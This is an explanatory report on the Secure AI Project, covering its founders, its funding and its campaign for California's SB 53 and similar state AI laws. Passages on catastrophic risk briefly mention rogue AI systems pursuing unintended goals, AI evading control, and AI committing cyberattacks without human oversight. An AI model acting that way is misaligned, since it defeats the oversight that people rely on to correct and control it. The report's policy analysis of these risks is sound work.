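# The Secure AI Project: founders, funding and campaigns for state AI safety laws

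## Who founded and runs the Secure AI Project, and who pays for it?

The Secure AI Project is a San Francisco nonprofit that develops and campaigns for laws to reduce the risk of severe harm from the most advanced AI systems. It works mostly in state legislatures. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher turned grantmaker, founded it with Thomas Woodside and is its chief executive. The group officially backed SB 53, a California law of September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. It has since supported similar bills in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois.

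These bills share a few terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with very large amounts of computing power; SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A safety framework, called a "safety and security protocol" in earlier texts, is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. SB 53 places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which train frontier models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including a less stringent transparency report, according to a review of the late amendments by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating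 the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that officially backs the bill and works with the author on it. SB 53's author was State Senator Scott Wiener. While the bill was in the Senate, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors: Encode, which began as a youth campaign on AI; Economic Security California Action; and the Secure AI Project, which was then only months old.

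### Founding date and legal form

The Secure AI Project was probably founded in late 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. The best evidence is Beckstead's homepage, *About Me* (2025), last updated on 18 February 2025, where Beckstead wrote, "I recently founded and lead the Secure AI Project". One online directory gives December 2024, which fits. Another gives 2022–2023, which does not fit because Beckstead ran a different organisation until November 2022 and then worked at the Center for AI Safety before starting this one.

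The clearest evidence of the Secure AI Project's legal form is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists "Secure AI Project, Inc." as the recipient of the group's grant. So the group is its own corporation. Many other grantees in that round received their money through a host charity such as Ashgro or Lightcone Infrastructure.

The group's tax status is unclear from the listing. Its name appears in a column headed "Receiving Charity", but so do Augur LLC and Ovelle Bio Corp. The status affects how much the group can lobby. American tax law lets donors deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity but limits the charity's spending on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without that limit, but its donors get no deduction. Some groups in this field have both kinds of organisation, as the Center for AI Safety does with its separate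 Action Fund.

The Secure AI Project is easily confused with the Alliance for Secure AI, a different nonprofit based in Washington. The Alliance launched in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign about the risks of advanced AI, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. It is a 501(c)(3) and mainly educates the public.

### Founders and staff

Beckstead has worked at several of the main institutions of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how money and effort can do the most good. Beckstead earned a degree in mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and then a philosophy PhD at Rutgers. While a graduate student at Rutgers, Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can and pledged half of all post-tax income until retirement to fighting global poverty, according to a biographical entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion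 site. Beckstead then became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival.

In 2014 Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, as one of its early employees. As a program officer, Beckstead worked on grants and research in areas that included science and machine learning for AI safety. According to the EA Forum entry, Beckstead also oversaw much of the organisation's work on global catastrophic risks.

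In November 2021 Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and ran its Future Fund. FTX collapsed a year later, and Beckstead and the rest of the Future Fund team resigned that month. Beckstead then did consulting work and became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its Action Fund had backed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

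After Yale, Woodside worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, and at the Center for AI Safety, where the other founder had also worked. The Center for AI Safety had already been involved in one legislative fight over a frontier AI bill in California. Together, the two founders had experience in grantmaking and policy research.

A third person, Koji Flynn-Do, "co-founded Secure AI Project" before moving to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, according to LawAI's staff page *Koji Flynn-Do*. Flynn-Do had earlier been a consultant on nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy and a researcher at Founders Pledge, both of which advise donors. Flynn-Do is now LawAI's chief of staff for US policy, so the usual account of who started the group names only Beckstead and Woodside.

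Scott Wisor, Andrew Doris, Lily Sands and Howie Lempel have also worked for the group. Lempel previously held leadership roles at Open Philanthropy, the charity Effective Ventures and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It is unclear whether Lempel is still involved. Lempel's biography in *Howie Lempel*, published by Forethought, a research organisation where Lempel sits on the board, describes consulting for and advising "people and organizations" on the transition to highly capable AI, without naming them.

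### Funding policy

The group says its policy is to accept money from individual donors and nonprofits but not from corporations or foreign governments. It does not publish a list of its donors.

Because the Secure AI Project refuses corporate money, the companies its bills would regulate cannot fund it directly. Its stated policy does not rule out personal gifts from those companies' employees or shareholders, and without a donor list, outsiders can learn of such a gift only if the donor discloses it.

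The Secure AI Project's best-documented donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, one of the developers that SB 53 covers. These ties are not evidence that Tallinn steers the group. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who has evaluated applications for the fund in three rounds, explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that Tallinn set up the fund largely to have other people make such decisions, so that acquaintances would stop trying to raise money from him.

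### The 2025 grant

The fund's entry for the Secure AI Project lists a total recommendation of $383,000 and, beneath it, a "speculation grant" of $520,000. The group did not receive the combined $903,000.

The fund lets a pool of people called Speculators approve early grants, known as speculation grants, on a rolling basis, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval, according to the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. An applicant also needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

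The main round is slower. In 2025, twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, each drew a curve for every applicant showing how much good they thought another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far to defer to each Recommender. Software used the curves to calculate suggested grants, which Tallinn could then adjust.

Under a rule at the foot of its table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund subtracts the speculation grant from the recommendation and pays the difference if the speculation grant is the smaller of the two. If the speculation grant is larger, it replaces the recommendation. The Secure AI Project's speculation grant was $137,000 larger than its recommendation, so the group received $520,000, which the fund had paid before the round ended. The grant was for general support, so the group could spend it as it saw fit.

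This was the largest speculation grant in the published table, followed by $490,000 for the RAND Corporation's policy centre. Somebody who could approve early funding evidently thought highly of the group. The Recommenders valued the group at about a quarter less than the grant, but this did not change the amount it received.

The Recommenders did not agree with each other about the grant. The three on the "Freedom Track" accounted for $331,000 of the $383,000, or 86%, while the six on the Main Track accounted for $33,000 and the three on the Fairness Track for $19,000. A simulated Recommender, built from the average of everyone's curves, added nothing. The fund says its method favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders could also publicly disown a grant they thought was a mistake, but none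 disowned this one.

The Freedom Track is meant for work on keeping AI from concentrating power and eroding liberties, but that does little to explain why the group did well there. The fund reported that Recommenders crossed track boundaries so often in 2025 that the labels lost much of their meaning. The track recommended $13.99 million in all, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

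The fund also recommended $516,000 for Encode, another of the three SB 53 sponsors, of which $504,000 came from the Freedom Track. One donor's money therefore supported two of the bill's three sponsors in the year it became law, although both grants were for general support and not tied to the bill.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also suggested that other donors give the group more. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund simulated the round with a larger budget. The Secure AI Project would have received a further $110,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, or a further $220,000 if it had been $15 million larger. These amounts are alternative recommendations to donors, not payments by the fund. The 2025 grant may not be the fund's latest to the group, because the fund planned to announce its next main round in September 2026 and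 pay those grants by the end of the year.

### Mowshowitz's endorsement

Mowshowitz also recommended the Secure AI Project to donors in 2025. The endorsement carries some weight because Mowshowitz leaves out organisations that look like a poor use of an extra dollar and sets a higher bar for new entries than the year before. Mowshowitz openly gives priority to groups that help ensure "AI does not kill everyone", and sees the most value in those that influence the policies of governments and AI companies. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, donors who doubt that danger have less reason to follow the advice.

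Mowshowitz's endorsement is not independent of the grant round, because he was one of the three Freedom Track Recommenders, along with Nell Watson and a person who chose to stay anonymous. He had also consulted for the Secure AI Project. The published figures do not show how much of the $331,000 came from each recommender, but the recommendations in the grant round and in the blog post may both be his. Mowshowitz also warns that he did not have time to seriously investigate every promising applicant, even though he put in well over the required hours.

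Some online directories, relying on the same post, wrongly credit the Secure AI Project with "big wins" at a major AI company. The passage is about the Effective Institutions Project, a separate organisation led by Ian David Moss that advises on AI governance. Mowshowitz wrote, based on private information, that it had "helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab".

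## What do its leaders argue, and what do critics answer?

The Secure AI Project wants the law to require safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and give developers incentives to follow the best practice in their industry. Its argument starts from promises that the largest AI developers have already made. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all volunteered to test their models and adopt safety frameworks, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Scott Wiener's office. But a company can break a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and a rival that promised nothing then has an advantage over a company that keeps its promise.

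Woodside argued for the first of these in July 2025, when Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), Woodside said the bill would give "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". Woodside presented the bill as following from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047.

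A month later Woodside told the San Francisco Public Press that the human-like abilities of recent chatbots are "emergent", meaning they arise from training without developers programming them in directly. The article, *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*, adds that dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, arise in the same way. If so, a developer has to discover them by testing, and outsiders learn of them only if the developer publishes the results.

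The evidence that companies cannot regulate themselves is weaker. The same article cites a 2024 Stanford index that grades developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 15% on explaining how their products affect people. That suggests companies disclose little when disclosure is voluntary, but it does not show that they break their safety promises.

### What a disclosure law delivers

SB 53 achieves the first part of the programme, since it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It achieves most of the second part by protecting employees who report severe risks, but late amendments removed contractors from that protection, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The group has also pursued this goal outside legislation by supporting a campaign, described in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, for AI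 companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies.

The third part, incentives, is the weak one. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Senator Scott Wiener's office also stressed that the bill creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. A developer therefore has a legal reason to describe its practices truthfully, but its reasons to improve them are mostly reputational.

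### Beckstead's argument about the far future

Both founders wrote about catastrophic risk before they started the group. Those writings express their personal views, not the group's positions, and a legislator could support a disclosure law without sharing them.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis, defends the claim that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. The argument runs as follows:

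1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.)
3. Some actions available now would change the course of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
4. If the future is worth that much and such actions exist, then their effect on the long-run future matters most.

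The third step holds even if an action improves the future by only one millionth. If the future could hold a thousand trillion good lives, making it one millionth better would be worth a billion lives, far more than almost any benefit to people alive today. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk of extinction removes 1% of the future's expected value.

For the second step, Beckstead assumes that a good period of history adds value to the whole, that the amount does not depend on when the period comes or how well other periods go, and that a risky prospect is worth its expected value. Some philosophers reject these assumptions. On "person-affecting" views, for example, creating additional happy people counts for less than helping existing people, or for nothing. Beckstead spends a chapter arguing against such views and another against the idea that further flourishing is worth less once there has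 been a lot of it.

Beckstead shows that the simplest principles behind the thesis lead to a harder problem, "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certainty of a finitely good one. But rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. Beckstead has no solution and recommends continuing to use the inconsistent principles "tastefully".

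Beckstead claimed only that the thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence. The thesis is not mainly about AI. Its opening list of possible catastrophes names climate change, future bioterrorism and nuclear war, followed by unspecified "dangerous future technologies". Beckstead published a shorter version of the argument in a 2019 Oxford University Press collection. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, cites the thesis as a precedent and tries to make the argument more rigorous.

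### Beckstead's 2022 probabilities

By September 2022 Beckstead had put numbers on the danger from AI. The Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning computer programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It offered $500,000 for analysis that moved one of its probabilities to a set threshold.

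| Claim | Probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes human extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

According to a footnote, these figures are Beckstead's personal probabilities and do not necessarily represent the team or its funders, although people often attribute them to the Future Fund. They are betting odds, not the output of a statistical model. Beckstead based the 15% largely on an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, but thought Carlsmith's own total was perhaps somewhat low. Beckstead estimated the arrival dates by blending several intuitive models. Because of progress in deep learning, Beckstead thought AGI within five to ten years could not be ruled out,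 but found no argument for such an early date strong enough to move far from the other models.

The 15% applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, so the overall risk in this forecast is lower. Beckstead described a probability curve that declines towards 2100, with about twice as much weight at the start as at the end. That curve implies a roughly 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070, which puts the overall risk at about 6% (15% of 40%), a figure the announcement does not state.

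The announcement also said the team strongly suspected that at least one of three possibilities was right: that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it should focus on different aspects of AI. After FTX collapsed, Beckstead added a note that the prizes would probably never be paid. The figures are now four years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what Beckstead believes today.

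### Woodside's paper on catastrophic risks

Woodside's account of the dangers is more concrete. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Woodside sort them into four classes:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems and hand over control to them.
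- **Organisational risks:** accidents happen because a developer has a poor safety culture or weak security, as in past disasters in nuclear power and spaceflight.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

SB 53 matches the first and last of these most closely. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the frameworks it requires must address AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that AI systems commit without meaningful human oversight; and AI systems that evade control. The law deals with races and poor safety culture only indirectly, by giving every large developer the same duties and by protecting whistleblowers.

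The paper also recommends stronger measures than the group obtained in California. These include legal liability for developers whose systems cause damage, external audits, and restricted access to the most dangerous models, none of which SB 53 requires.

### Whether vague frameworks bind anyone

Some of the sharpest criticism of SB 53 comes from people who want more regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, called the law a good first step but opposed copying it nationally. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply while saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also remove an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new framework.

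The law limits this freedom a little by requiring a framework to explain how the company tests for catastrophic harm, guards against it, responds to incidents and secures its systems. But as the Carnegie Endowment noted, the law does not set standards for the content, so a company could comply by covering each topic poorly.

Defenders of such a law usually argue that publication lets experts, journalists and competitors criticise a weak framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that this has value. But it argues that outsiders still cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, and that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes the California experts' own conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification.

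The group responds by supporting independent audits. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the group was already sponsoring, would have required them from 2030, the San Francisco Public Press reported. When an industry lobbyist objected to a similar rule in Illinois because no American company is accredited to audit frontier models, the group's Scott Wisor replied that there are ways to audit them, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

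Audits address only half of the objection, because an auditor can find that a company has broken its promises but cannot make it promise more. A law needs a minimum standard to do that. Americans for Responsible Innovation favoured the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature had passed by then, which required "reasonable" safety protocols and barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Such a standard would protect the public better against frameworks that promise little, but courts and regulators would have to decide what is reasonable in a field where experts still disagree.

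### The cost of a patchwork

AI companies and their investors have mostly raised a different objection, that every state will write its own rules. OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support but warned that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Anthropic supported the bill early but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by placing excessive burdens on commerce between states.

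The best reply to warnings of a patchwork comes from lawyers and policy analysts outside the group, who have compared the laws that states passed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national compliance standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three. It also reports that OpenAI, one of the companies that had warned of a patchwork, has endorsed the shared approach as the basis of a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

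That makes the objection weak as a description of the laws so far, though it could still prove right about later ones. Illinois already requires audits, which the other two states do not, and each new state could add a duty of its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that American bills differ in how they decide which companies to cover, and that most but not all include loss of control among the risks. Similar wording does not settle the constitutional argument either, because fifty identical laws could still burden interstate commerce if courts accepted Andreessen Horowitz's reasoning.

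Supporters of state action add that the alternative may be no law at all. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told the San Francisco Public Press that waiting for Congress "is not a coherent strategy". Calvin was speaking for Encode, not the Secure AI Project, though the two groups were sponsoring the same bill.

### Disclosure and the size of the danger

A duty to publish documents looks like a small response if AI could end human civilisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a company that discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require the company to reduce that risk, and it gives the government no emergency powers to intervene. Even Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

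Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, answered this kind of criticism in a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She argued that state bills do not each have to be transformative, because every win raises the bar for the next. This reply again comes from an ally, not from the Secure AI Project itself.

Beckstead's thesis, written long before SB 53, suggests a further defence. If the future is as valuable as Beckstead argues, a law that lowers the risk of extinction even slightly is worth a great deal. But by the same reasoning, settling for a weak law when a stronger one could pass would be a serious loss. The defence therefore depends on a political judgement about what could pass, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is some evidence that a much stronger bill could not have become law in California at the time.

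Later events fit Revanur's prediction. Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) described three federal proposals that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. None of the three would override stronger state laws. It is harder to say whether the state disclosure laws helped produce these proposals, because AI systems also became much more capable over the same period.

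## What did the group do for SB 53, and what does the law require?

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Both houses passed his first, SB 1047, in late August 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes its main provisions. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut down the whole system. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have overseen these rules.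 If a model caused deaths or damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group.

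For SB 53, Wiener dropped the state board, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the penalties for harm. He kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that universities and startups could use.

### From whistleblowers to transparency

The spring 2025 version of SB 53 protected employees who reported a "critical risk" at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, and it set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. It did not require developers to publish anything about safety. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project were already sponsoring the bill in March, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

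The sponsors and their allies explained the whistleblower provisions in a joint letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They argued that AI researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know that a product is dangerous, but that broad non-disclosure agreements may stop them from telling the government. Existing law protects employees who report illegal acts. That covers most safety hazards in older industries, where a hazard usually involves breaking some rule, but AI had so few rules that a company could do something dangerous without breaking any.

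The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to SB 53, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May. Wiener had not yet added the disclosure rules, so the vote is not evidence that senators supported them.

The experts published their final report in June, and Wiener amended the bill in early July to follow it. The amended bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made further changes on 16 July, including yearly independent audits from 2030 and an exemption for companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

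Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported the new bill at that hearing but complained that the committee had been given only about a week to review it. She urged Wiener to settle the remaining differences with industry and make sure Newsom could support the result.

### What the bill lost in September

Wiener spent the rest of the summer negotiating with Newsom's administration, companies and other interested groups. The resulting amendments were so large that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee, which approved it 12–1 on 11 September. The committee's two analyses show how far the bill had moved:

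| | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developers disclose whether they have it | No rule |
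| Who can update the coverage | State board | Attorney general | Legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Developers often hire outside testers and auditors to look for dangers in their models. The loss of whistleblower protection for contractors leaves these people unprotected if they report what they find.

The definition of a critical safety incident also narrowed. The July version of the bill included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The final law counts such access only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose most powerful model was stolen could have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone was hurt.

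A few changes made the bill stronger. One lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk "catastrophic" from more than 100 to more than 50. Another gave some basic transparency duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which had none after the July hearing.

The Assembly passed the bill by 45–7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), but staff wrote that analysis the same night, before the roll call was available. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a bill tracker, lists 59 votes in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the three leaders of the expert group said the law moves California towards the "trust but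 verify" principles in their report.

### The Secure AI Project's own part

The best record of what the Secure AI Project argued is a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses attributes to it and a coalition of technology equity groups. The letter matches parts of the bill to four recommendations in the experts' report:

- Developers should disclose how they manage severe risks.
- They should publish the results of tests they run before releasing a model.
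- The state should collect incident reports from developers and the public.
- The law should protect employees who report dangers even where the company has broken no law.

This was a sensible way to argue for the bill, since the main obstacle was the governor, who had vetoed the last one and then commissioned the report. The letter traces one numbered subsection to a particular sentence in the experts' report. The letter's writer knew the bill closely, but that does not prove that the group drafted any of it. Legislative staff list the three sponsors together as the bill's "source" and do not credit any of them with particular provisions.

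The letter describes the bill as it stood before September. In it, the group publicly praised the attorney general's power to update which developers the law would cover, a provision that negotiators later removed.

The other sponsors were more visible at the two hearings of the Assembly privacy committee, which allowed only two supporting witnesses each time. CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that the July witnesses were Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action. Olle returned in September with Adam Billen of Encode. Meagan Subers registered the Secure AI Project's support in July, and Doug Subers did so in September. They were probably outside lobbyists, because CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing shows Meagan Subers speaking for a different organisation, the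 Omidyar Network.

Olle argued for CalCompute in both appearances, noting that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Encode brought 20 students to Sacramento to lobby legislators. It also collected endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, for a July press release by Encode AI. The wider coalition included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology.

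### Companies and trade associations

Anthropic was the only large AI developer on the privacy committee's list of supporters. In its letter, Anthropic shared the sponsors' worry that competition could erode voluntary safety programmes, and said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Supporting the bill therefore required little of Anthropic, but its argument could still be right.

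OpenAI, which offered mild support but warned about conflicting state laws, is not on the list on either side. At the September hearing, Assembly Member Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken a position. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

The organised opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and thought $1 million was too much for "a possible paperwork error". This objection slightly overstates the danger, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. The associations also saw no reason to write special whistleblower rules for one industry, and worried that hackers or foreign governments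 might obtain the risk summaries that developers send to the state.

Their best argument was that revenue is a poor measure of danger. The governor's experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. Wiener answered that startups should not carry the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI. That is a reason to limit startups' costs, but it does not show that their models are safer.

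According to a Project Liberty newsletter, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz made nearly the opposite complaint, warning that the law could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. The final text gives little support for this concern, because a company below the revenue threshold has few duties, and only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Wiener's office says training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

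### What developers must now do

Suppose two independent companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and one had $600 million in revenue last year while the other had $300 million. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the first is a large frontier developer.

| Duty | Developer with $600 million | Developer with $300 million |
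|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | None |
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Basic facts plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Send confidential summaries to the state | None |
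| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, plus an anonymous internal channel | No retaliation |
| Civil penalty under the act | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

In the last row, both companies must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The attorney general could not use it against the smaller company even if that company concealed a fatal incident.

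The smaller company can also move into the higher tier without growing. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, so a takeover by a larger business could push the company's total over $500 million.

Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

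The same office receives the confidential summaries about internal use. These matter because a company may use a powerful model in its own research long before selling it, and a transparency report is due only when it releases the model to others. Developers must send a summary every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule."

A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and generally describe and justify what they removed.

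The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, including violations of SB 53, but SB 53 does not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

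### Whether 10^26 operations still identifies the frontier

Almost everything in SB 53 depends on the computing threshold, which by late 2026 no longer tracked the most capable models well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

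The statute's computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, which makes the threshold harder to avoid. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* treats this as a cumulative count. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model.

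If Kaplan's figures include all of these stages, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer as long as it had trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. But it would have to publish a framework and transparency reports only for models above that threshold. The law encourages but does not require incident reports for smaller models. The whistleblower rules also protect a frontier developer's covered employees who report dangers from its smaller models.

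Anthropic voluntarily publishes detailed reports on its models, so the gap may make little difference to what the public learns about Claude. But the law's purpose was to stop such disclosure from depending on a company's goodwill. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models became.

Legislative staff wrote in September 2025 that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model. Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general could have responded by changing which developers the law covered. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend new definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

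### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the state does not have to publish any figures on how it is working until 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will then begin publishing yearly reports on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised totals. The underlying documents and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law.

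Outsiders can check whether a large developer has published its framework and whether a new model came with a transparency report, but they will have a much harder time telling whether the company reported an incident on time.

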